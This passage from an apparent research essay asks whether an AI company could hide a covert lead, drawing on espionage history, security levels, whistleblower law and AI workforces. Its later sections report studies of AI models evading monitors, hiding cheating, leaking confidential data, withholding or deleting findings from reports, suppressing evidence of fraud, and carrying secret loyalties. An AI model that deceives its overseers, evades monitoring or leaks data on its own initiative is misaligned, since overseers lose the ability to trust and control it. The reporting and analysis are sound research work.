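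For a company hiding a lead, stolen conversations could be almost as damaging as a stolen model. Researchers discussing their results would reveal how far ahead they were, and a thief can copy text much faster than the enormous files of a trained model. Outsiders trying to judge how well AI companies kept their secrets also went more than a year without knowing about one of the most relevant cases, and they learned of it only because somebody told a newspaper.

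A White House memo of April 2026 concerns distillation, a way of copying an AI model without a break-in. The copier opens accounts with an AI company, sends its model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The copy is usually weaker than the original but much cheaper to develop. Distillation is a serious commercial problem for companies that sell access to their best models, but a small threat to a covert lead, because outsiders cannot question a model that only the company's own staff can use. A competitor would learn little about the hidden model by distilling the weaker one that the company sells.

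### What would it take to stop a state?

RAND, an American research institute, has proposed five levels of security for AI models, each defined by the strongest attacker that a laboratory could reliably defeat. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, lists them as follows.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget | Attacker's time and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Several days |
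| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks |
| 3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million | Several months, about 10 people |
| 4 | Intelligence agencies on an ordinary operation | Up to $10 million | A year, about 100 people |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion | Several years, about 1,000 people |

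Dean counts a laboratory as reaching a level if it has a 95 per cent chance of preventing the attacker at that level from stealing its best model within two months. He put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in December 2024, and thought that Google might be at level 3. The danger from insiders held the first two back, since he assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading company could work with the model's files every day. He expected American companies to start moving to level 3 in 2026, mainly by limiting how quickly data could leave their data centres. Most of the security professionals he polled thought that reaching level 5 would require help from the government.

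These are an outsider's informed guesses, and they are 20 months old. Dean also wrote them to support a fictional scenario in which China steals the leading American model in early 2027. But even if every laboratory has since moved up a level, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not withstand an ordinary operation by a good intelligence service. Google might withstand an ordinary operation, but not a top-priority one.

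Dean distinguishes stealing a model from stealing the ideas behind it. He defines stealing the ideas as taking one kilobyte, less than a page of text, out of the ten most important kilobytes that a company produced in the last month. Restricting the data centre's connections does not prevent this. An employee could remember a kilobyte, and Dean thinks a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might get it. He says this is about a million times less data than a model, but his own figures, one kilobyte for the ideas and two terabytes for the model, differ by a factor of two billion.

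Revealing that a lead exists takes even less information. "Our AI now does most of our research" is under 40 characters. A laboratory could reach level 5 in protecting its model and still have an employee reveal this secret over dinner. The KGB heard about the radioactive bomb from Hiskey's friend in roughly this way.

Dean also estimates how many insiders are passing secrets to a rival, whether willingly or under pressure. He assumes that 0.5 per cent of American employees with access to the most important information were doing so at the start of his forecast, rising to 1 per cent in 2026. That is five people if there are 1,000 such employees at the start, and 20 of the 2,000 he expected in 2026. At 0.5 per cent, the company team of 320 in the middle estimate above would have an 80 per cent chance of including at least one informant, and a team of 50 would have a 22 per cent chance.

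Those results are not independent support for the Los Alamos calculation. Dean took his starting figure from the Manhattan Project, so both rest on the same few spies. He is also more pessimistic than the Los Alamos rate of 0.2 per cent alone would justify.

### Travel limits in China

Dean's poll gave some indication that security professionals consider American laboratories more likely than Chinese ones to contain foreign spies. One possible reason is that China can control its researchers' movements. *The Wall Street Journal* reported early in 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway had to report their plans before leaving and say whom they had met after returning. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal China's progress in AI and that the United States might detain one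 of them as a bargaining chip. DeepSeek was reportedly holding some of its employees' passports.

Such rules would have stopped Pasechnik, who defected while attending a conference abroad. They also make it harder for a foreign officer to meet a researcher somewhere safe. They do less to stop an employee from contacting a foreign service from home, and they may create the resentment that leads someone to do so. The authorities worried about this even while Chinese companies were giving away their best models for anyone to download, because an engineer can reveal what a company plans to build next and how many chips it has, which a published model does not.

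An American company could not easily copy these measures. It can forbid work laptops in some countries, as Google effectively did by limiting network access there, but it cannot stop employees from travelling there on holiday. Even an American government programme would face constitutional obstacles if it tried to watch its researchers as closely.

### Have spies already got in?

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that studies the security risks of advanced AI, give the boldest answer. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (April 2025), they judged that all the leading American laboratories were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party). They advised the US government to assume that China already knew every important method those laboratories used.

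They based this on more than 100 interviews over a year, and on earlier work with people inside the companies. Some insiders had told them that states were regularly stealing leading models. One researcher mentioned a running joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI laboratory, because China was probably spying on everything it did. A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would have let someone copy the company's most valuable model unnoticed. He said managers knew about both and left them unfixed for months. A former senior intelligence official described unpublished Google research that had ended up with university students in China.

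Several interviewees also described how Chinese agencies pressure people through relatives in China, starting with small punishments such as restricting a family member's healthcare. Because this pressure could turn even a loyal employee with no political sympathies into an informant, a poor background check would be even less useful than it was at Los Alamos.

Nearly all of these sources are anonymous, and the published text has passages blacked out, so outsiders cannot check the most serious claims. The Harrises base their judgement that every laboratory is penetrated chiefly on one former defence official with counterintelligence experience. They admit in a footnote that they have no specific information about which Chinese companies received the secrets. They were also arguing for a much more secure national project. A security flaw does not prove that anyone exploited it, and their advice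 to assume the worst is a sensible rule for planning, not evidence that the worst has happened.

The Harrises' best evidence is their own experience. As independent researchers with no official position, they were hearing about confidential training runs as early as 2020, through friends and industry gossip. If two outsiders could learn this much, a large intelligence service very probably could too. The Harrises make a good case that the laboratories were easy to penetrate, but a weaker one that China had penetrated all of them.

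The state of Chinese AI does not show how well American laboratories keep their secrets, either. Dean put the leading Chinese developers about six months behind the Americans in 2025. They might have lagged because they had not stolen the methods, or because they had stolen them but lacked the chips to use them. A government that knew how far ahead an American company was might also respond in ways that took years to become visible, such as building power stations.

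The Harrises also suggest that Beijing might have a better idea of OpenAI's progress than Washington, a situation that recalls the Manhattan Project. American intelligence agencies face legal limits on spying on American companies, and one former researcher told the Harrises that laboratories were trying to stop staff from talking to the government. A company that hid a lead from its own government and the public could still fail to hide it from the rival it feared most.

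Ding is the closest thing in the public record to a foreign spy at a leading American AI developer, and a judge found too little evidence that he meant to help a foreign government. The lack of a clearer case is weak evidence that there are no spies. In August 1945 the Army didn't know about any of the four Soviet spies at Los Alamos. An AI company also usually announces its new model within months, and after that few people have much reason to ask whether a rival already knew about it.

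## Would a leak be believed?

A spy's accurate report of a covert AI lead would expose nothing if its recipients did not believe it. German officials, for example, received several warnings about Enigma and explained them all away. Belief also matters little unless the recipient can act on it. A member of the public who believed a post about a secret model could do little except repeat it, but a regulator could demand the company's records and a rival government could change its spending.

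### Moscow's doubts about its best British spies

The Soviet Union had excellent sources in wartime Britain, but for a time it thought they were frauds. Kim Philby told Moscow that he had got into British intelligence through a journalist he happened to meet after the fall of France. He then found that his fellow spy Guy Burgess was working there too. KGB headquarters refused to believe in this coincidence, according to a New York Review of Books review of three books on the Cambridge spies, and made Philby write out his life story repeatedly so that it could look for discrepancies. When he became head of the SIS section that worked against the Soviet Union, headquarters asked him for a list of British spies in Russia. He said there were none, and headquarters took this as proof that he was working for the British.

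By 1944 a KGB analyst, Elena Modrzhinskaya, had compiled a dossier arguing that all five of the Cambridge spies, including Philby, Burgess and Cairncross, were double agents. She reasonably found it incredible that Britain would give critical work to men with known communist pasts, but Britain had done so. Headquarters eventually cleared the five spies.

The suspicion probably reduced the value of what Moscow had stolen. Burgess passed on 4,604 documents between 1941 and 1945, and Soviet translators never got to much of his material. Lownie, in *Stalin’s Englishman*, argues that the more explosive his information was, the less Stalin's circle trusted it, and that they ignored whatever did not fit their assumptions. He admits that historians rarely know who in Moscow read a particular document or what they did about it. But Stalin certainly made this mistake in another case. Lownie quotes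 the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who notes that Stalin dismissed American and British warnings of the German attack in June 1941 as an attempt to damage his relations with Hitler.

### Beria and the atomic reports

Soviet intelligence was just as wary of the first reports about the atomic bomb, but it had a way to check them. The Wilson Center's *Yellow Notebook No.1 Translated* contains former KGB officer Alexander Vassiliev's notes from the agency's files. They describe how headquarters handled the New York gossip of 1941 about an enormously powerful explosive. Headquarters guessed that the explosive was uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Although the doctor who passed on the gossip had vouched for his friend as someone who did not exaggerate, headquarters asked its London station to verify the story through Cairncross, whose information came from a different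 government.

Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, was harder to convince. Cook writes in *Radioactive Leak* that Beria thought the 1941 reports were probably a ploy to lure the Soviet Union into expensive, fruitless research. Material from Cairncross, and later from a source inside the British bomb project, removed some of his doubts. Even after the government decided in 1942 to explore building a bomb, Beria told the scientists that if the intelligence proved to be a deception, they would all go "into the cellars".

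The Soviet government started work on a bomb before its intelligence chief fully believed the reports, because a small research project was a cheap precaution in case they were true. A rival that heard of a covert AI lead might also assign researchers or order chips while its analysts were still arguing over the report. A one in five chance that the report was right could be enough for that, but the rival would want to be much surer before it sabotaged a data centre.

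Even after Hiroshima proved that an atomic bomb was possible, Beria, whom Stalin put in charge of the Soviet project in August 1945, still distrusted the scientists building one. According to the Nuclear Museum, they were under constant surveillance, and Beria was particularly suspicious of their director, Igor Kurchatov. That November, Beria sent the physicist Yakov Terletsky to Copenhagen with 22 questions for Niels Bohr, who had advised the scientists at Los Alamos. He chose Terletsky over more experienced physicists to keep Bohr from learning how much the Soviets knew. When Terletsky asked how to obtain uranium-235 in quantity, Bohr replied that the theory was no secret. Anyone who tries to check a leak about AI will have Beria's problem, because asking a well-informed question will reveal to the lead's holder that somebody has talked.

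### Curveball

American intelligence made the opposite mistake before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. An Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, told the German foreign intelligence service, the BND, that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile laboratories. The laboratories did not exist, but the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. In a National Intelligence Estimate in October 2002, the American agencies jointly judged with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, repeated this to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The National Security Archive notes that both major official American inquiries traced Powell's claim mainly to Curveball.

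Curveball's account was detailed and technically plausible, and it explained why UN inspectors had found so little. American agencies had also badly underestimated Iraq's biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War and were anxious not to do so again. When satellite images showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the vehicles used, analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary structure to deceive them. Three other sources, with one report each, seemed to support him. One of them later took his story back. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already issued a notice that another was a fabricator, but it forgot to withdraw his report, and analysts kept using it.

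American officials had plenty of warnings about Curveball. The BND would not let them question him, and said that he spoke no English. An American official who met him in May 2000 found that he spoke it very well and seemed to have a hangover. In the autumn of 2002, a German representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be making it all up, but added that his service would deny this if asked. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* describes a last warning, which a CIA officer gave the director, George Tenet, by telephone around midnight before Powell's speech. Tenet reportedly answered "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. He later said he did not recall any such warnings.

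In the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, five senior officials from Germany's BND say they told the Americans that Curveball had never claimed to make germ weapons or to have seen anyone else make them. The BND had a reputation to protect, and the officials' account is hard to reconcile with the American record, in which Curveball described being present at an accident with biological agents that killed several colleagues.

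The CIA was also slow to correct the mistake. One of its analysts went to Iraq in 2003 and reported serious doubts about Curveball. The presidential commission found that the agency hesitated to call him a fabricator because of how it would look to its own leaders and to the administration (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The CIA formally withdrew his reports in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

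Britain had relied on some of the same material. A review chaired by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported in July 2004 that SIS had depended on five main sources on Iraq's weapons. SIS had since withdrawn one source's reports, and another's came partly from a doubtful sub-source. A third had mixed what he knew with what he had heard from others. SIS still considered the other two reliable, and their reports had been the least alarming of the five.

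The review did not regard exiles with a motive to exaggerate as a major cause. It put more blame on long chains of hearsay, and on SIS for asking good agents about matters beyond their usual territory. SIS had also trusted new agents too readily because sources were scarce and ministers wanted answers, and staff cuts in the 1990s had left it short of experienced officers to check them. Secrecy made things worse, because SIS restricted one influential report of September 2002 so tightly that the government's technical experts never saw it. SIS withdrew the report the following July.

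A leak about AI could easily go wrong in the same ways. A finance manager would know the company's computing bills, but one who said that a new model had taken over most of the research might only be repeating office gossip. An intelligence service might also keep such a report from the few people who could judge it, especially if they worked for competing AI companies. The Butler review found that past underestimates influenced analysts more than past overestimates did. Similarly, officials who were surprised by DeepSeek might be too quick to believe the next rumour of a Chinese breakthrough.

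### Getting past the hype

AI researchers and executives have announced so many breakthroughs that a true report of a secret one could be lost among them. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* imagines a researcher who posts online that the intelligence explosion has started, and asks what details might convince the public. The author expects people to dismiss a claim that the AI can design bioweapons or greatly speed up research, because they have heard such claims before. They might take news that an AI had already done real harm more seriously. Pointing to huge new data centres would not help, because companies are building those anyway.

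A reader replied that the researcher should bring proof, such as logs of the AI doing research by itself, examples of its results, internal papers, or a large enough volume of internal correspondence. The author accepted that whistleblowers could be more credible than the essay had allowed, and advised potential whistleblowers to work out beforehand what evidence they would need and whom they would contact.

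Evidence would make a leak much easier to believe, but some kinds are much better than others. A forger with an ordinary AI model can produce a convincing log or a short exchange of emails. Thousands of messages are harder to fake, because they mention meetings, journeys and absences that a journalist can check. The best evidence is a result that outsiders can test without trusting the person who sent it, such as a mathematical proof or a working attack on secure software. The result would have to be beyond the best systems that outsiders know about. One such result might still be luck or the work of a brilliant person, but a dozen in unrelated fields would be very hard to explain without a hidden AI.

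Internal papers that prove a breakthrough may also explain how to repeat it, so a whistleblower who only wanted to warn the public could end up giving the method to every competitor. Leaking logs or results mostly doesn't carry this risk.

### What would convince a journalist, a regulator or a rival?

A journalist would check that the source worked at the company, look for a second insider and ask the company to comment. The company's reply could matter as much as the documents. For example, Anthropic promptly confirmed the Mythos leak, which ended any argument about whether it was real. A company that wanted to hide its lead could say that the papers described a failed experiment, and the journalist would have no right to look inside the company to check.

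A regulator with the power to inspect can begin with a much weaker tip. Researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, as Scher points out, so a search of their files may confirm or refute an informant's claim. Inspectors could also interview staff, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows its inspectors to do. If they use polygraphs, a failed test should only prompt further checks, because scientists have not established that polygraphs screen people reliably. Inspectors could also ask to use the company's best model, but they would need to check that the company had not supplied a weaker one.

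A rival state does not need evidence good enough to publish or use in court, and it can compare a spy's report with intercepts and stolen files. Like Beria, it would worry mainly about being deceived. A government might invent an AI breakthrough to frighten a rival into wasting money, and a company might exaggerate one to attract investors. A stolen copy of the model would remove nearly all doubt, because the rival could test it. Without a copy, two ordinary sources working separately, like Fuchs and Hall, would be more convincing than one with exceptional access, though the rival would still need to find out whether both had heard the same rumour.

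### Legal protection and rewards

Insiders with good evidence also need somewhere safe to take it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are less sure, because effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a cheating government has and how loyal they are. They suggest letting employees read, in confidence, some of what their employer has told inspectors, and arranging regular meetings between employees and inspectors. An employee could then point to a specific false statement, which is easier to check than a general warning and reveals fewer secrets.

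California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, could give an insider something definite to report. It requires the largest AI developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, and an insider might know that a summary was false. The law also forbids developers to punish employees for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. But it protects only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager, not the press. Someone who knew only that the company was two years ahead might have nothing to report under the law.

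The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the Act, and the European Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. The directive protects people who go public only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger or a failure by the authorities to respond. The Act mostly concerns AI that a company sells or puts into use in Europe. It excludes national security and most research before release, so a company that kept a model in the laboratory might not breach the Act.

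In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect employees and contractors, whatever their job, if they reported that a company was failing to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no other law. A large hidden lead might well count as such a danger. The bill would also cover reports of security flaws that could let someone steal the technology. Staff who saw OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers might welcome this protection.

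None of these measures pays informants. Scher's model for rewards is the programme run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. That programme might already apply to a company that misled its investors about a hidden lead. But informants receive a share of the penalty, so they get nothing if the company has broken no law, and little if the penalty is small. SB 53 allows a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. At the SEC's top rate of 30 per cent, an informant would receive at most $300,000 per violation, less than Anthropic spends on its average employee in three months.

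For a researcher in an authoritarian country, asylum for the whole family could be worth far more than money, but it is also more likely to attract invented stories. The SEC pays whistleblowers only after it has tested their claims and collected a penalty, whereas a frightened informant needs asylum before anyone has finished checking. One CIA officer wrote that Curveball had been more forthcoming while he needed help with resettlement, and had possibly been "embellishing, a bit". A government could reduce the temptation to exaggerate by basing its offer on the informant's access and the danger they face, not on how alarming their story is.

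### How false alarms weaken true ones

Suppose outsiders think there is a 1 per cent chance that a certain company has a covert lead. If it does, there is a 50 per cent chance that someone claiming to be an insider will reveal it online within a year. If it does not, there is still a 10 per cent chance that someone will make the same claim. Once the claim appears, the chance that the lead is real is:

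(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.048

That is about 5 per cent, and it falls to 2.5 per cent if false claims become twice as common. Now suppose that half of the true claims come with convincing documents, but only one in 100 of the false ones do. A claim with documents then has a 72 per cent chance of being true, or 56 per cent if false claims double. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a claim with good documents can remain credible even when there are many false claims. If forgery became easy and half of the false claims had equally convincing documents, having documents would not make a claim more likely to be true, and the chance would drop back to 5 per cent.

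One comment on *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that a laboratory with a covert lead could arrange a steady supply of fake leaks about intelligence explosions, so that nobody would listen to a real whistleblower. The comment offers no good evidence that any laboratory has done so, and pranksters and enthusiasts already spread false rumours without a laboratory's help.

A false alarm that governments act on can do more lasting damage than an online rumour. In the winter of 2021–22, the American and British governments warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, which it did on 24 February 2022. Several European governments had been sceptical of the warnings, partly because they remembered what the same two governments had said about Iraq.

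## Would replacing staff with AI make the secret safer?

A holder that fears leaks can try to reduce the number of people who could leak, and AI may let it reduce that number much further than General Groves could. Bostrom pointed out that an AI has no disgruntled employees to bribe, and later writers have made a fuller case for this.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* expects a very small team of scientists to direct thousands of AI workers during a secret intelligence explosion. This is its reply to people who think a company could never hide one because hundreds of employees would have to know. It agrees that hundreds of people would struggle to keep such a secret. To explain why AI workers might be more discreet, it imagines a researcher on a secret military project in North Korea who cannot leave the site for years, takes frequent lie-detector tests and knows that someone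 monitors every conversation. Treating people like this is expensive and makes them less productive. Similar precautions would cost very little with an AI system, because it never goes home and has no legal rights, and its owner can store everything it reads and writes.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a few people might use AI to seize power, points out that even dictators need soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse an order. A small group with sole access to very capable AI would need fewer willing helpers. Having fewer helpers would also leave fewer people who might inform on the group. Forethought expects that once AI can develop AI, perhaps only a project's senior leaders will have access to its best systems. It thinks such a group could plausibly have much more powerful AI than anyone else realised, which would be a covert AI lead.

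All this assumes that AI can do nearly all of the research. In September 2026 Anthropic still judged Claude Mythos 5.1, then its most capable model, to be well below its human researchers and engineers.

### Stealing, corrupting or questioning an AI worker

The features that make AI workers easy to control would also help a thief. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, points out that an organisation can pause, copy and interrogate an AI system in ways that are impossible with a human officer. Anyone who stole the system could do the same. A rival could question a stolen model for as long as it liked, while a recruited researcher can pass on only what they remember or can safely carry out. If the employer keeps a record of everything its AI workers write, that record is also worth stealing, because it contains the project's whole history. By contrast, the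 hacker who got into OpenAI's messaging systems in 2023 could read only what employees had happened to type.

A rival might also tamper with a model. Forethought describes AI systems with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve their owner while working for somebody else. It considers a project's own leaders most likely to arrange this, but says foreign adversaries might too. Fuchs could report only what one physicist saw, but an entire AI workforce might derive from a few compromised systems, which could pass the loyalty on to the models they trained. In April 2025, Forethought thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, but it expected advances in AI to make this much easier.

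Some models may reveal secrets to unauthorised people even without tampering. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it could not check somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another recent model. The finding was not about project secrets in particular, but it suggests a problem for compartmentalisation. Managers can keep two groups of scientists apart, but an AI assistant that works with both could reveal each group's work to the other if it accepted a claim that they were authorised to see it.

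AI workers also make mistakes. In July 2026 OpenAI described an unreleased model that published its results on a public website, although its user had told it to share them only inside the company. The model was following a second set of instructions that conflicted with the user's, and had no grievance or intent to warn anyone. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reported that Claude models had contacted the police and filed visa forms during tests. A detective who followed up a tip like that could discover a secret project.

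Monitoring should catch some of this, but it has a poor record with human insiders. Graves cites Robert Hanssen, who worked in FBI counterintelligence and spied for Moscow for more than two decades. He knew what the monitors looked for, and AI systems might learn this too. Anthropic rated Mythos 5.1 among the best models it had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. Investigators have one advantage with AI that they lacked with Hanssen, because researchers can now partly translate a model's internal activity into words. Graves describes this method showing an earlier Mythos model considering how to avoid detection after it had cheated on a training task. She concludes that AI is not safer than human staff by default.

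### Would an AI worker report its employer?

Researchers have tested whether AI models will act as whistleblowers. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its Claude 4 models drew early interest to the question by warning that the models might contact the authorities if a user showed them evidence of wrongdoing and told them to take the initiative. The programmer Theo Browne then built SnitchBench to test this on models from several companies.

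Willison (2025), in *How often do LLMs snitch?*, describes a test in which a model acts as an auditing tool at a fictional drug company and can write logs and send emails. It reads internal documents showing that the company is hiding deaths in a clinical trial. When the instructions also told models to act boldly in service of their values, they contacted a government agency in 77.8 per cent of runs and the media in 18.9 per cent. Claude Opus 4 always contacted the government, while OpenAI's o4-mini did so in just over a quarter of its runs. When Willison repeated part of the test, o4-mini wrote only to the company's own compliance and legal staff, but DeepSeek-R1 sent tips to ProPublica and *The Wall Street Journal*. He thought the models behaved this way because they were told to act boldly, an instruction that an employer with something to hide would be unlikely to give.

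*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent test that is closer to the case of a covert AI lead. Each model acted as an assistant to the safety team at a simulated AI company. The assistant discovers that the company is about to publish a misleading safety result. According to the announcement, a new model resists a certain attack even when the attacker uses 150 examples, but an older test shows it failing at 15. Leaders review the concern and tell the assistant to drop it. The company then releases the model, the head of evaluations resigns and the old results disappear from the shared drive. No colleague suggests going outside the company, though the assistant can see that an external audit team exists.

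The researchers ran this 20 times with each of 13 models and counted a disclosure only if the model itself sent confidential information outside without permission. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in three runs, six other models once each, and the other six never did. That is 9 runs out of 260, or about 3.5 per cent.

Even this low rate could matter in a large AI workforce. If each run had an independent 3.5 per cent chance of a disclosure, 20 similar situations would give about an even chance of at least one. However, Lynch and colleagues were searching for scenarios that made models misbehave, and a real project might never produce one like this. They had also refined the scenario on some models more than others, so the differences between models mean little. Some models may have behaved differently because they suspected a test. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. A covert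 lead also need not involve deception about safety.

The count also leaves out indirect leaks, in which an AI helps a person disclose the secret. In an earlier version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email the auditors but could not. It then gave a hesitant junior researcher evidence she would not have found herself, told her which outside channels she could use, and helped her word a post to researchers at other companies. It repeatedly said that it would not ask her to risk her career, but it had already given her the means and a reason to act. An AI worker could therefore make the remaining human staff more likely to talk.

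Developers are trying to prevent models from whistleblowing on their own initiative. OpenAI's published rules forbid it, and Anthropic's tell Claude to prefer cautious steps such as raising a concern or refusing to continue. Rivasseau and Fung (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, tested 16 models in a simulated company, and most chose to suppress evidence of fraud and harm to protect the company's profits. A holder could probably find or train a model that would rarely report it, but could not be sure how the model would behave in untested situations.

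AI workers may also keep secrets from the people they work for. In *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) told models that they were research agents whose reports often leaked to the military, and that they had made a discovery, such as a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93 per cent of its reports, and in 57 per cent of runs it deleted the result without reporting the finding. Three newer models rarely deleted anything, and reported it when they did. A holder that relied on a model like GPT-5.6 might not know the full extent of its lead.

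### The people who remain

Cutting staff removes potential whistleblowers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that in at least 90 per cent of its cases the whistleblower was an employee of the organisation at fault. An AI company with 50 people on a secret project has fewer potential whistleblowers than one with 320.

But each of the 50 would probably know more. An engineer in a large team may understand one component, while a scientist who directs thousands of AI workers has to understand how the parts fit together. This extra knowledge makes little difference to whether the lead comes out, but a spy who had it could pass on much more besides, and the report would be easier to believe. In a small team, everyone might have the broad view that Fuchs and Cairncross had.

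A rival would also have good reason to concentrate on these people. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Mulligan (2026) argues that AI will make human sources more valuable. Mulligan is a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, and the views are his own. He expects AI to make satellite images and other technical intelligence so cheap and widely available that they give no country much advantage over its rivals. He compares this to betting on horses, where statistical models made some gamblers rich in the 1980s but are now so common that instinct matters again.

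Mulligan also expects AI to flood electronic channels with convincing fakes. If a country faked ten phone calls for every real one worth hearing, an eavesdropper would not know which to believe, but a human source might know which call was real. His third reason is that AI may make electronic messages less secure, while an officer and a source can still pass information by hand.

He adds that many people who work on AI have mixed feelings about it. Some might help the United States in order to stop China from winning, but others care much more about the danger AI poses to everyone, and a recruiter could appeal to that fear. Hall's wish to prevent an American monopoly on the bomb was a similar motive.

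AI will help spycatchers too. Mulligan describes cameras and small drones that could follow an intelligence officer everywhere, with software to pick out suspicious meetings. He also accepts that intelligence from human sources is worth less overall when fewer people have access to secrets. But he argues that each additional source would still be valuable, which depends only on some people keeping access. He is probably right in the case of a hidden AI programme, where a handful of leaders would still know what the AI had achieved and what they meant to do with it.

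Dismissed staff are another risk. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* doubts that dismissals alone would alert outsiders, because companies cut staff for many ordinary reasons. One of its reviewers doubted that a company would replace its staff at all, since AI companies tend to respect their employees' wishes and are slow to reorganise. The essay gives this objection little weight if senior leaders are determined. But the researchers would know what had replaced them, and some might resent it or be frightened by it. The South African weapons workers had served loyally for years before they threatened to sell their secrets over redundancy pay.

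### Fifty people instead of 320

The table shows what happens if AI lets a company manage with 50 people who know the secret, starting from the middle estimate of 320 and the Los Alamos rate of spying.

| People who know | Yearly rate per person | Expected spies in two years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 0.001 | 0.64 | 47% |
| 50 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 50 | 0.003 | 0.30 | 26% |
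| 50 | 0.0064 | 0.64 | 47% |
| 50 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 63% |
| 50, plus 270 former members | 0.003 for the 50, 0.001 for the others | 0.84 | 57% |

Cutting the team from 320 people to 50 makes it less likely to include a spy as long as each member's rate rises by a factor of less than 6.4 (320 divided by 50). If a rival had a fixed number of recruiters and spread their time evenly, each member of the smaller team would receive 6.4 times as much attention. If the chance of recruiting someone rose in proportion, cutting staff would not reduce the risk of a spy.

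A threefold rise seems more plausible to me than a sixfold one, although it is only a guess.

Some people will refuse no matter how often a recruiter approaches them, and the company can keep the staff it trusts most. Even at three times the original rate, the chance of having a spy falls from 47 to 26 per cent.

The comparison changes if we count the damage each spy could do as well as the chance of having one. With the tripled rate, the small team has 0.30 expected spies and the large one has 0.64, so the expected damage is equal if each spy in the small team can give away about 2.1 times as much. Someone who oversees the whole project could easily give away that much more than someone who works on one component. A small team therefore helps a company more if it mainly wants to hide that it has a lead than if it mainly wants to protect its methods.

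Replacing staff with AI makes the secret safer only to the extent that the people replaced never learned it. In the last row of the table, all 320 people already know about the lead when 270 of them leave the project, so the number who could reveal it does not fall, and the chance of a spy rises to 57 per cent.

These figures leave out leaks through the AI workers. At the Los Alamos rate, the company with 50 people and a tripled rate would still be safer unless its AI systems had more than about a 29 per cent chance of leaking the secret within two years. With staff as loyal as Bletchley Park's, the 320 people would have only a 1.4 per cent chance of including a spy, and a 0.7 per cent chance of a leak through the AI systems would cancel the benefit of replacing most of them.

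## Would something other than a person give it away first?

A programme that replaces staff with AI still has to hide its buildings, chips and electricity use, and it may need more of all three because AI workers also run on chips. An outsider could notice these before anybody talked, as the Soviet Union probably did by satellite with South Africa's nuclear test site.

### Satellite images and electricity

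A large data centre is easiest to recognise from above by its cooling equipment. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) worked out how this sign fades as a site gets smaller. Ten thousand H100s use about 10 megawatts and give off as much heat, so they need rows of cooling towers or large chillers. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres, and very few buildings of that size have cooling towers. With 1,000 chips, the site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. With 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container with an ordinary air-conditioning unit.

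The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single test of a program Joshua Clymer built to find data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that an intelligence agency might do better.

The limit also applies to power, not to computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that each year chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. On the same 10 megawatts, chips three years newer than the H100 could therefore do the work of about 41,000 H100s. By Barnett's figures, that was enough to train a frontier model in 2025, although the leading companies have since moved to larger clusters.

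Infrared images add some information. SatVu, which sells them, advertises in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that they can confirm whether a site is operating. But the heat from a secret training run looks the same as the heat from a video service. A state could also build underground. The digging would probably be visible, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that images may not distinguish a buried data centre from other underground construction.

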